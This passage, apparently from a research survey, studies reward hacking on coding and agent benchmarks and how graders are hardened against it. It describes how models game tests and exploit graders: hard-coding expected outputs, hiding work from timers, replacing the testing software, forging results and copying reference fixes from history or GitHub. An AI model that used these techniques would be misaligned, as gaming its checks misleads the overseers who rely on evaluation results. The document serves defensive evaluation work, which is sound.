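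Rajan first discarded any passing patch that matched the reference fix apart from spacing and comments. For the rest, another model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran it twice with the reference fix, dropped any input whose result varied, and then ran it with the suspected exploit. A patch counted as an exploit only if its result differed from the reference fix's on at least one remaining input.

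The share of the 49 tasks that looks exploitable depends on the attacker and on how strict the label is:

| Attacker | Some patch passes the tests | A passing patch behaves differently from the reference fix | It differs on an input that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix (average of three runs) | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

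In the first two rows, the attacker saw the first 30 lines of the reference fix and was told not to reproduce it. Sonnet 4 sometimes did anyway, so three of the 14 tasks it appeared to exploit had no real exploit. With the stronger attacker, the exploitable share of the same tasks rose from 22.4% to 57.8%. The tests had not changed, so such a figure means little unless the attacker is named. Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28, 29 and 28 tasks in its three runs, but not always the same ones, for a total of 35 different tasks.

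Hiding the reference fix made mislabelling much more common. Of the 91 patches that passed the tests with the fix hidden, 28 (31%) were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the attacker could see it. The attacker described one of its supposed exploits as a "minimal true fix". If a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests may well be the correct one. The model may also have memorised some fixes, since the benchmark is public and dates from 2024. Anyone who collects exploits from attackers that can't see a reference solution can expect a good number of them to be correct fixes.

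A patch can also behave differently from the reference fix without being wrong, which is why the last column of the table is so much lower. Rajan studied this in a public training set whose creators had selected the data by running tests. Of 873 patches that differed in text from the reference fix, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer on an input that the bug report described. A model reviewed these 169 and classified 60 as wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless variations, such as in ordering or formatting, and 18 as unclear. A second model found more wrong fixes, and the two reviews together give a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled these cases. In a second training set, the first review put the rate of wrong fixes at 5.4%.

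It seems best for a suite to include only the strict cases as exploits and leave out the unclear ones. An entry that wrongly labels a legitimate solution as an exploit rewards engineers for rejecting that solution, which is worse than losing some coverage by omitting a real exploit.

Correlation with public leaderboard results can't be used to distinguish a good set of labels from a flawed one. The check relies on the theory that models should do unusually well on exploitable tasks. Across 134 submissions, models' solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the tasks Sonnet 5.5 had exploited than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was 27.1 points for all tasks whose tests Sonnet 5.5 had passed by any means, so most of it reflects tasks that are easier to pass. A modest effect remained when Rajan combined the attacker's three runs. The original 14 labels, including the three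 mistaken ones, also produced a gap of 14.1 points, which random sets of tasks matched 8% of the time.

### Exploits that nobody asked for

Most of these exploits come from models instructed to cheat. Submissions from ordinary use are arguably better material, because they show what policies actually produce. Rajan eventually confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the first training set, and 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded runs in a newer set from NVIDIA. On the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a software benchmark, 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models were wrong. So were 4 of the 142 leaderboard runs that passed again when Rajan rebuilt them. These rates are low, but each is a lower bound because the checks covered only a few inputs.

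Deliberate attacks find exploits faster. Attacks with one or two attempts in each of two settings exploited 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, whose maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing it, and 9 of 112 from DeepSWE. Two newer benchmarks of command-line tasks had fewer exploitable tasks, 2 of 62 and 1 of 67. In this part of the audit, an attack counted only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. Each exploit therefore came with a test that rejected it, as a sound grader should.

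### Running the test instead of asking a judge

Rajan's results show the risk of leaving such additional tests to a language model. In an earlier experiment on the 49 tasks, a model wrote new tests that were supposed to block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it, so a grader that included them would have rejected the correct answer. Some of these faulty tests had ordinary bugs, such as importing code from the wrong place. One required an encoding function to decode text.

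Discarding the tests that rejected the reference fix removed the most obvious errors. A judge then read each remaining test and decided whether it would block its exploit. Of the 42 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 16 (38%) were wrong. In all 16 cases, the test accepted both the reference fix and the exploit. When Rajan skipped the discarding step, the judge reported that seven exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The first version of the audit had relied on such verdicts and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired.

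These numbers come from eight exploitable tasks and one family of models, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Checking exploits by execution is still cheap enough to adopt, since the attacks and checks on the 49 tasks cost about $14 in model fees. Before adding an entry to a suite, its builder can run the exploit against its target grader, compare the exploit's behaviour with that of a reference solution, and run the honest control against the same grader. The builder then needs a judge only for questions that no program can decide.

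The software that runs the entries needs checking too, as two mistakes in Rajan's pipeline show. One program looked up exploits by their position in a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits it used were not the ones Rajan had verified. Another program applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither mistake produced an error message. In a regression suite, a partly applied exploit will usually fail, and the grader will wrongly appear to have caught it. Each entry should therefore have a fixed identifier and an unalterable copy of the submission, and the replay should stop with an error if it can't apply the whole submission.

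One honest control per task is rarely enough. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a task with 11 stored solutions, all of which passed the repaired grader. A model then solved the task afresh, and its program failed because it needed a file that the repaired grader no longer received. The fixer restored the file, and the new solution could be added to the controls.

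### One complete entry

A task from Rajan's audit shows what a finished entry could contain. Django, a framework for building websites, mishandled binary data that arrived in a Python object called a memoryview. Sonnet 4 wrote three patches that passed the tests. One always returned the value that the test expected, whatever data it received. Another worked for text but failed on other binary data, which was the case in the bug report. The third used a different method from the reference fix but gave the same result on every input tried. The first two belong in the suite as exploits, and the third, although it came from an attacker, is an honest control. The entry for the first patch might read as follows, with a class from BenchJack's list:

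| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | django-11133, patch 0 |
| Task | Make Django's web responses return the binary data held in a memoryview |
| Kind of exploit | Hard-coded answer: the patch returns the test's expected value for every input |
| Stored form | Frozen submission, kept as a complete patch |
| Expected verdict | Reject |
| Class | V6, evaluation logic gap: the tests are too narrow to expose a fixed answer |
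| Grader it beat | The task's original tests in SWE-bench Verified |
| Evidence for the label | Behaves differently from the reference fix on an input that the bug report describes |
| Date found | April 2026 |
| Finder | Claude Sonnet 4 in Rajan's audit, with instructions to cheat and access to the tests and part of the reference fix |
| Honest controls (expected verdict: accept) | The reference fix, and the attacker's third patch |

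## What does rerunning old exploits catch?

Engineers learn something new from rerunning an entry only if the grader has changed. The most informative published example is the KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, in which stored attacks and honest solutions served as a regression suite. The attacks exposed some bad repairs, and the honest solutions exposed others that the attacks could not.

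### How the loop repairs a grader

The full loop uses three language-model agents. A hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task, with up to three attempts per round and summaries of its earlier failures. If it succeeds, a fixer studies the exploit and edits a copy of the grader to block it. A solver then attempts the task honestly. If the new grader accepts the solver's work, the repair stays. Otherwise the loop discards the repair, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong. The loop ends when the hacker fails all three attempts in a round, or after ten rounds.

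Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. It is weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which produced the stored attacks. To offset this, the hacker could read the grader's code, but the stronger models could not. On KernelBench, the single reference solution replaced the solver.

All 100 tasks in the experiment use the same grading code, so without coordination 100 fixers would each have to protect the same clock. To avoid this, the researchers gave the fixers a shared pool, where a fixer could add any repair that was not specific to its own task. When the pool contained something new, a task skipped its next attack and its fixer imported the additions instead. Over 14 rounds, including these import rounds, fixers on 45 tasks made 171 additions. The final grader for the first task, a matrix multiplication, contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Bad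 repairs could spread through the pool as easily as good ones.

### The stored attacks

The 15 public strategies behind the hinted attacks all predate the loop. Eleven interfere with how the grader runs, checks or times a program. Three exploit predictable test problems, for example by returning a constant where the right answer is always close to zero. The last skips redundant steps in the reference program, which is hard to distinguish from legitimate optimisation.

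Old strategies like these do recur. Of the 589 submissions that Lin and colleagues flagged in their kernel benchmark, 259 used less precise arithmetic than the task required, 134 tampered with timing functions, 100 hid work from the timer and 67 reused a stored result. These four strategies, all among the 15, account for 95% of the flagged submissions. But the benchmark's checks were built around known kinds of exploit, so the 95% can't show that new kinds are rare.

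Zhong and colleagues argue that replaying stored attacks against every version of the grader is fair because the attackers never saw its code or verdicts, so they would have written the same programs for any version. That seems right for attackers with no feedback, but a policy in training does get feedback, so replay can overstate how well a repair would work against it.

### Why the fifth version looked worse

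The loop left two over-strict checks in the grader. After it finished, the researchers had a fixer relax them in the final version, then made the same changes to earlier versions. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro's submissions against the first task's grader.

| Version | Over-strict checks | Hinted attacks accepted | Unhinted attacks accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
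| Original | None yet | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 2 | Relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5 | Relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 5 | In place | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8 | Relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 8 | In place | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 11 | In place | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Round 13 | In place | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 13 | Relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The relaxed grader improved sharply by round 2 and then got much worse by round 5. The attacks were identical, so the change wasn't due to the attacker. The grader accepted one of the 49 unhinted attacks at round 2 and 30 at round 5. It also accepted over 30 more of the 133 hinted attacks at round 5 than at round 2.

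This relaxed grader never ran in the loop, though. The fixers' actual round 5 grader accepted only 5% of the hinted attacks, but it also rejected every honest solution. One of its checks disabled tools that a program can use to inspect the software around it. The standard function for loading a custom kernel needs those tools, so honest kernels failed. Many of the exploits probably failed for the same reason, without being detected as exploits. When the researchers relaxed the checks, most of the apparent protection disappeared. By round 8, the fixers had added other defences that blocked the same attacks, and relaxing the checks let none of them back in.

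The study doesn't explain why the relaxed grader was weaker at round 5 than at round 2. Perhaps the fixers had replaced a narrower defence with the over-strict one, so removing the over-strict one left nothing in its place. The researchers' edits, designed for the final version, may also have removed a defence at round 5 that only later versions duplicated. Either way, a score of 5% on the exploits was a very poor guide to how much strength the grader would keep when researchers tried to make it usable.

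A suite built only from Claude Opus 4.7's attacks would have missed the problem. At round 5, the grader accepted 15% of the model's hinted attacks and 2% of its unhinted ones, whether or not the checks were relaxed. The hinted rate was up slightly from 11% at round 2, and the unhinted rate had not changed.

### An import that undid a good repair

The loop briefly corrected itself at round 11, an import round in which no hacker took part. After importing the latest repairs, the fixer wrote an honest solution that loaded a custom kernel in the standard way, and the grader rejected it. The fixer then narrowed the check that had rejected it. The revised grader still blocked every stored attack and now accepted 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions.

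The improvement didn't last because fixers on other tasks had not run this test, and their broader version of the check was still in the pool. In rounds 12 and 13, the first task's fixer imported that version again, and the share of honest solutions accepted fell back to zero, although the reference solution passed throughout.

The exploit score was 0% before the repair, after it, and after the import that undid it, so only the honest controls revealed these changes. If the fixer had stored its test solution and rerun it after each import, the import at round 12 would have failed at once. This is the practical reason to rerun exploits and honest controls together after every change, including one that only copies in someone else's repair.

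The honest controls also need variety. The round 11 grader accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The second over-strict check ran each timed trial in a new thread, a separate strand of work inside the program, to catch submissions that hid work in the background. Opus tended to write programs that set up their own connection to NVIDIA's mathematics library in one trial and reused it in the next, where it was no longer valid. Gemini's programs used a shared connection, so the check didn't affect them.

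Faulty repairs are an old problem in software. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues) examines incorrect fixes in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Graders are unusual because an over-strict repair improves the number engineers are watching, the attack success rate. When an ablation in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* removed all the checks on repairs, the success rate of attackers who could read the grader fell from 63.1% to 57.5%, but the honest pass rate also fell, from 91.2% to 71.2%.

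The overall exploit rate can hide a regression even when honest controls are present. If a repair blocks ten old exploits and reopens ten others, the rate stays the same. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), which studies language models repeatedly repairing the code that configures cloud systems, compares individual checks instead. It counts a regression whenever a check that passed after one repair fails after the next. A stricter count leaves out mixed results, such as a change that breaks encryption for one of two storage areas. This avoids ambiguity but misses real damage. The more sensitive count seems better for a grader suite, because an exploit that starts working again on one task is worth investigating even if it still fails on the others.

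### A grader that only seemed robust

The stored attacks were most useful when the loop stopped too early. In one variant of the experiment, the hacker could not read the grader's code and the fixers had no shared pool. The hacker ran out of exploits by round 2, and the loop marked the grader as robust. The grader accepted as many honest solutions as before, so those results showed no sign of a problem either.

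On replay, however, the supposedly robust grader still accepted 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's hinted attacks, compared with 62% for the original grader. It accepted 44% of Claude Opus 4.7's hinted attacks and 61% of its unhinted ones, the same as the original grader. Only the acceptance rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted attacks fell sharply, from 76% to 20%. The repairs had apparently fixed the sort of exploit that a Gemini model tries without hints, and little else. The attacks collected from other models and from people included exploits that the hacker had not found.

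Developers have used a similar stopping rule. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes an agent that checks the training environments for known exploits and searches for new ones. The developers reran it after each round of repairs until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any of them. The agent uncovered many exploits that the developers had not seen during training, but its eventual failure to find more depends on what it could think of. Checking the known exploits is a useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on the agent rediscovering them.

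In the main KernelBench run, by contrast, the hacker could read the code and the fixers shared repairs. The suite saturated while the hacker was still finding new exploits.

One exploit from the loop raised the speedup ratio by slowing the reference program. On one task, the hacker made the reference do useless work, and the grader recorded a 93,862-fold speedup. Attackers without access to the code did not find this exploit in any of 49 attempts on that task. One of the 15 public strategies also slows the reference, by changing a setting, so the suite already included an example of this kind of weakness. But replaying that strategy tests only whether the reference can be slowed through that setting.

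### Less success on Terminal Bench

KernelBench was a favourable case because all its tasks shared one grader. Zhong and colleagues also ran the loop on 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, this time with a language model as the solver. The known exploits were eight strategies devised by people, all of which replace or hijack software that the grader relies on. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried each strategy once per task.

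The success rate of these hinted attacks fell only from 50% to 39%. The success rate of unhinted attacks fell from 39% to 17%, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. After a judge removed legitimate solutions from the attack figures, the success rate of hinted attacks fell by only 6.5 percentage points. After the repairs, 92% of the tasks were still vulnerable to at least one of the eight strategies, down from 100%.

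Differences in method partly explain why the results differ from KernelBench. The attacker seems to have made new attempts against each version, since the reported rates for the same original graders vary slightly between runs. It was also told that the defences might have changed and that it should adjust. A hinted attack like this is harder to stop than a frozen program. The loop's hacker was also less familiar with the eight strategies and rarely came up with such ideas by itself. And the graders ran in the same container as the agent, so they depended on software that the agent could already have altered.

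Task variety is another obstacle. Bercovich and colleagues note that the exploits in their collection are specific to individual tasks, which makes them harder to patch than a flaw in shared grading software. A few tasks can't be fixed in the grader. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that its contents can't be recovered, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. A stored exploit for this task will keep succeeding until somebody redesigns the environment, and a fixer pressed to reject it would have to reject honest work too.

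The solver model had to succeed only once after each repair, so a repair could pass this test while blocking other honest solutions. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer blocked fake results by comparing the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This check also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different but reasonable formula.

Some graders had this fault before anyone tried to harden them. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) and found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks. The most common problem, present in 57% of the 28, was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. One grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, although the instructions never mentioned this. Users had proposed fixes for some of the faulty tasks, but some of these fixes only loosened a check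 until the reported symptom went away. The fifth KernelBench version shows why engineers should replay the exploits after loosening a check as well as after tightening one.

### Repairs that helped old exploits

The strongest evidence for replay comes from comparing three versions of the Terminal Bench loop. The figures for the original graders combine all three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

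| Graders | Hinted attacks that passed | Unhinted attacks that passed | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Hacker reads the code, shared repairs | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |
| Hacker reads the code, no shared repairs | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Hacker can't read the code, shared repairs | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |

The column for hinted attacks shows that the known exploits succeeded more often against the graders in the last row than against the original graders. The rise of 4.6 percentage points could be chance, but after a judge had removed legitimate solutions, it was 7.8 points, from 42.9% to 50.7%, which is unlikely to be chance alone (p = 0.002). Without that column, the last row might look like the best compromise, because unhinted attacks succeeded about half as often as before and the graders accepted nearly as much honest work.

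Zhong and colleagues suggest that a hacker without access to the code never tried the kind of exploit in the eight strategies, so the fixers never defended against it. The repairs also added commands to the grading process, which gave those exploits more commands to hijack. The researchers based this explanation on reading the repaired graders and did not test it separately. A team that measured only fresh attacks and honest solutions would have adopted graders that were more vulnerable to exploits that were already public.

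### Checking each repair by running it

A repair can also fail because it changes something that has no effect. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which an agent copied the official fix from the project's stored history. The task's settings also referred to that fix, but in a field that the testing software never used, so deleting the reference would have achieved nothing. The effective repair removed the fix from the history in the agent's environment. When the researchers rebuilt that environment and replayed the agent's commands, the fix was no longer there.

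The researchers also require the repaired task to accept honest solutions, and they then have models attempt it again. If the exploit fails but no model can solve the task honestly, they do not yet consider the task ready for use. In one case from another benchmark, three models had downloaded a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct from its parts. After the researchers cut off internet access, one of the models' nine new attempts succeeded, which was enough to show that the task was still possible.

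For programming tasks, much of this checking can be automated. Rajan had a model write tests for the 324 wrong fixes from one public training set. For 290 of the wrong fixes, a test accepted the reference fix and rejected the wrong one. No test the model wrote did both for the other 34, so those exploits still have no trustworthy repair.

Even a repair that passes both checks may block only the recorded exploit. In another SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues stopped an agent from reading a hidden test through the project's history. The replayed exploit then failed, but a readable copy of the test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts.

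## What can still be exploited once the known exploits are blocked?

Wang and colleagues compared old exploits with new ones on all ten benchmarks they had audited with BenchJack. For each benchmark, they gave a second coding agent the exploit and the list of flaws, and the agent patched the benchmark once. They then replayed the original exploit on the patched version, and had BenchJack audit that version and try to build a new exploit. BenchJack reads the benchmark's code, so the new search was a verifier-aware attack.

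The patches cut the original exploits' success rates to near zero on almost every benchmark. But the new search showed that the share of tasks that could be exploited had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, the first four in the table.

| Benchmark | Tasks the first exploit beat | Tasks a new exploit beat after one round of patches | Weakness behind the new exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
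| WebArena (web browsing) | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 (6%) | The grader accepts an answer that lists many possibilities |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 (8%) | The grader accepts an unsupported claim that a task is impossible |
| AgentBench (mixed tasks) | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 (15%) | Some checks run in the agent's own container |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 (23%) | A submission can interfere with the software that runs the tests |
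| NetArena (computer networks) | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) | A submission can alter a library that the grader also uses |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 (80%) | A submission can forge test results |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 (90%) | The agent can replace the testing software |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 (95%) | The agent can replace software that the grader runs |
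| MLE-bench (machine learning) | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 (99%) | The agent can work out the answers from public data |
| FrontierSWE (long software projects) | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 (100%) | The agent can write the file that holds the reward |

A suite of the ten original exploits would have been nearly saturated after one round of patches, even though most of the benchmarks were still easy to exploit.

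On AgentBench, the first exploit beat 300 database tasks and no others. The new one beat 135 operating-system tasks, so replaying the first exploit on every task in the benchmark would not have revealed that those 135 were vulnerable.

Some patches failed because they were too specific. On SWE-bench Verified, the patched grader rejected submissions containing a file with one of several suspicious names, so the new exploit interfered with the tests from an ordinary file. On SkillsBench, a cleanup step deleted suspicious files only if they were below a certain size, so the new exploit used larger ones. Project Zero found that software vendors also tend to write patches that are too specific.

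### Bugs and design flaws

Wang and colleagues think that the benchmarks differ mainly in where the grader's evidence comes from, and that the best predictor of whether a patch holds is whether that evidence comes from a different user account, process or container from the agent's. If the agent and the grader share a container, the agent can often tamper with the patch itself. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the patch protected the channel that carried the test results to the grader, but the agent had administrator rights in the same container and could replace the program that wrote those results. The researchers call flaws like this "design choices to be undone" rather than bugs.

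The distinction doesn't explain the whole table, because separation prevents the agent from tampering with the grader but doesn't help if the answers are public or the grader checks the wrong thing. The researchers count MLE-bench among the benchmarks with the right structure, since its patch moved the private answers out of the agent's container. A new exploit still beat 74 of its 75 tasks by matching the test questions to public data on the internet. In OSWorld's 29 remaining tasks, the grader checked the wrong thing. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to say so. The patched grader required the agent to take three other actions before giving up, so the new exploit waited three times first.

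The researchers then ran three rounds of patching and attacking again on the four benchmarks where the first patches had worked best. The exploitable share fell in every round, ending below 10% on all four and reaching 0% on WebArena and OSWorld.

This is a good result for well-designed benchmarks, but it is probably weak evidence about the other six. The researchers chose these four because their first patches had held up, and only a third of AgentBench's tasks were exploitable to begin with. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also wrote both the attacks and the patches, so 0% means only that Claude Code could find no more exploits.

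### Moving the grader out of reach

The direct remedy for a shared container is to grade in a separate sandbox. Harbor, the framework behind Terminal-Bench, lets a task's designer do this and list which files are copied from the agent's sandbox to the grader's. The grader can check only those files and not, for instance, a program that the agent left running, so a task that asks for a working web server would need a redesign.

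*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes exploits that worked on a benchmark that graded work in the agent's own container. The original grader restored the test files before running them but did not restore other software. The researchers wrote a scripted agent that earned full reward by replacing a program the grader relied on, without changing any source code. Some real agents, when they could not download a fix, altered the project's stored copies of outside libraries. Neither change appears in the patch that the agent is supposed to submit. The new procedure applies that patch to a fresh copy of the environment and grades it there, so the agent's other changes do not carry over.

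The researchers also blocked internet access while the agent worked, except for the connection to the model. A leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed only 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. When the network was open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs even on the repaired set of 642 tasks, and downloaded the task's own repository in 25.

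A fresh container can't stop an exploit that is part of the patch, because the patch goes into the new container too. Several of the exploits Rajan found on this benchmark after its repair worked this way. One replaced a program for rewriting search queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two inputs the tests tried. It isn't surprising that such weaknesses survived. Dan and colleagues repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks, but much of that work was meant to stop graders from rejecting correct solutions. Their engineers discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests and added one check to another task, but did not write new tests.

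### Separation followed by repeated repair

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* combines separation with a repair loop and measures what each contributes. It tests whether today's cheaper models can protect graders against stronger models. GPT-5.6-Luna repaired the graders on Terminal Bench and SETA, and GPT-5.6-Terra repaired those on KernelBench. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the repaired graders.

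The first step, separation, is automatic. A program runs the reference solution in a disposable container and compares the files before and after. It uses the differences to list the outputs, which are the files the grader will receive. The grader then runs in a clean container with copies of those files. The first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the agent's whole working folder. KernelBench's grader has to run the submitted program to time it, so the researchers also moved the clock into a separate process.

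The loop then works much like the one that Zhong and colleagues built, with a hacker that can read the grader's code and gets three attempts per round. The fixer can change the grader, the agent's environment or the list of outputs. Each proposed repair must pass three gates:

- A reviewing model checks that the repair has not weakened or hidden the tests, or changed what it means to complete the task.
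- The repaired grader must accept every honest solution stored for the task.
- A solver that has seen only the original instructions must complete the task.

If a repair fails at any gate, the fixer gets the evidence and can try again. The loop adds each new honest solution from the third gate to the stored set of honest controls. It stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if it has made at least one repair and all the attacks on the current version have failed. The whole process cost about $1.45 in model fees per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task.

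The gates protect against different mistakes. Without the replay of stored solutions, Claude Opus 5's honest attempts passed 87.6% of the time on Terminal Bench, compared with 91.2% under the full procedure. Removing only the fresh solver had almost no effect on honest attempts, but verifier-aware attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time, up from 63.1%. It isn't obvious why a check on honest work would affect attacks, and the difference may partly be due to chance in which repairs the loop made.

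### Three attackers with different information

The researchers tested each grader in its original state, after separation and after the full loop. They told all the attackers to cheat, and gave the verifier-aware ones the grader's code and the list of outputs, but no hints. Each model made three attempts per task in each condition, and a rewarded attempt counted as an exploit only if a judge confirmed it. The table gives the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once.

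| Benchmark and state of the grader | Honest solving | Unhinted attack | Hinted attack | Verifier-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, original (102 tasks) | 96.1% | 87.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Terminal Bench, separated | 99.0% | 47.1% | 27.5% | 99.0% |
| Terminal Bench, after the loop | 98.0% | 17.6% | 6.9% | 71.6% |
| SETA, original (155 tasks) | 96.8% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
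| SETA, separated | 98.1% | 76.8% | 54.2% | 98.1% |
| SETA, after the loop | 94.8% | 50.3% | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| KernelBench, original (53 tasks) | 100.0% | 98.1% | 90.6% | 100.0% |
| KernelBench, separated | 100.0% | 7.5% | 11.3% | 98.1% |
| KernelBench, after the loop | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

The original rates do not measure how exploitable these benchmarks are in general. For Terminal Bench, the researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit.

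The most striking results are on KernelBench, where the success rate after the loop fell to 0% for both hinted and unhinted attacks, but verifier-aware attacks still succeeded on 47 of the 53 tasks (88.7%). This gap depends on what the attacker can see rather than on whether the exploits are known or new, because the unhinted attacks were also new searches. They used the same model, graders and number of attempts as the verifier-aware attacks, and neither kind received hints. The only difference was that the verifier-aware attacker could read the grader's code and the list of outputs.

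The hinted result on KernelBench is also less independent than it looks. The seven hints summarise exploits that the researchers had collected in preliminary runs of the same kind of loop, and the loop's hacker and fixer shared notes carried over from earlier runs. The fixers had probably already seen most of these kinds of exploit. The eight hints for Terminal Bench and SETA are a fairer test because they came from public reports by other people.

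On Terminal Bench, separation alone cut the share of tasks on which unhinted attacks succeeded from 87.3% to 47.1%, but it did little to stop attackers who could read the code. Almost all the protection against them came from the repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol's verifier-aware attacks even succeeded more often after separation, in 89.9% of attempts compared with 82.4% before, for no clear reason. The list of outputs also needed repair. When the researchers froze the first, generous list, Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks still succeeded in 86.6% of attempts at the end of the loop, compared with 63.1% when the fixer could change the list.

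The remaining weakness looks smaller when counted by attempts instead of tasks. After the repairs, the share of verifier-aware attempts that succeeded on KernelBench fell from 98.1% to 81.1% for Opus 5, from 95.6% to 62.9% for Sol, and from 64.2% to 44.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The repairs clearly made exploits harder to find, but they eliminated every successful exploit on only a few tasks.

Protecting the benchmarks reduced honest pass rates most on SETA. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on honest attempts fell from 92.5% before the loop to 84.5% after it, and Opus 5's fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. On the other two benchmarks, no model's rate fell by more than about two percentage points.

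### How a repaired clock failed

A grader can survive a long series of attacks and still fail against a stronger attacker, as one KernelBench task shows. The task was to write a faster program for averaging a large array of numbers. The hacker's first three exploits tampered with or copied the reference program's results, so the fixer restricted what the submission could read and change. The fourth exploit did the work properly during the correctness check but not during the timed runs, so the fixer made the grader check every timed run. The fifth stored a correct result and returned it each time, which worked because every timed run used the same input. The fixer then supplied new inputs for each run.

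All five repairs passed the gates. The hacker then failed three times, and the loop marked the grader as robust. Opus 5 later attacked the grader by moving the calculation from the GPU to the CPU, where the grader's clock did not measure it.

Li and colleagues had already seen programs on this benchmark do work that the timer didn't measure, so the last exploit was new to this grader but belonged to a known class. The repaired grader blocked each form of an exploit that the loop's hacker had tried, but neither the hacker nor the fixer extended the idea to work done where the timer couldn't measure it.

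### When hints make an attacker worse

Hinted attacks succeeded more often than unhinted ones on the original Terminal Bench graders, but less often after separation. Opus 5's success rate fell from 95.4% to 18.3% with hints and from 69.9% to 30.1% without them. Sol showed a larger reversal, falling from 88.2% to 3.9% with hints and from 43.5% to 19.9% without them.

The reason is probably that the hints all involve tampering with software that the grader uses. After separation, the grader uses its own clean copy, so the hints lead the attacker to tamper with a copy that no longer affects the grade. An attacker without hints is more likely to look at the task's outputs and find a check that is too weak. The prompt warned hinted attackers that the defences might have changed, but this apparently didn't stop them from wasting attempts.

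An ablation supports this explanation. After fifteen rounds of the repair loop without separation, 82.0% of Opus 5's hinted attempts still succeeded, compared with 33.3% of unhinted ones. The repairs were much less effective against the known exploits than changing where the grader runs.

A hinted attack is not always a harder test than an unhinted one. A structural change can make an entire list of hints obsolete, and the suite's score then improves much more than the grader does. On Terminal Bench, separation removed most of the hinted attacks but left 99.0% of the tasks exploitable by an attacker with the code.

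### A fixed bank of attacks

An obvious way to use a library of exploits is to give a fixer many attacks at once and have it make one thorough repair. The researchers compared this with their loop on the same 102 Terminal Bench tasks. For each task, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated grader, from at most 45 attempts, and then made a single repair. They tried this with and without the gates. The table gives the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

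| Repair method | Honest attempts | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Fixed bank, one repair, with gates | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Fixed bank, one repair, no gates | 83.0% | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| Repeated search, 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Repeated search, 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
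| Repeated search, 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

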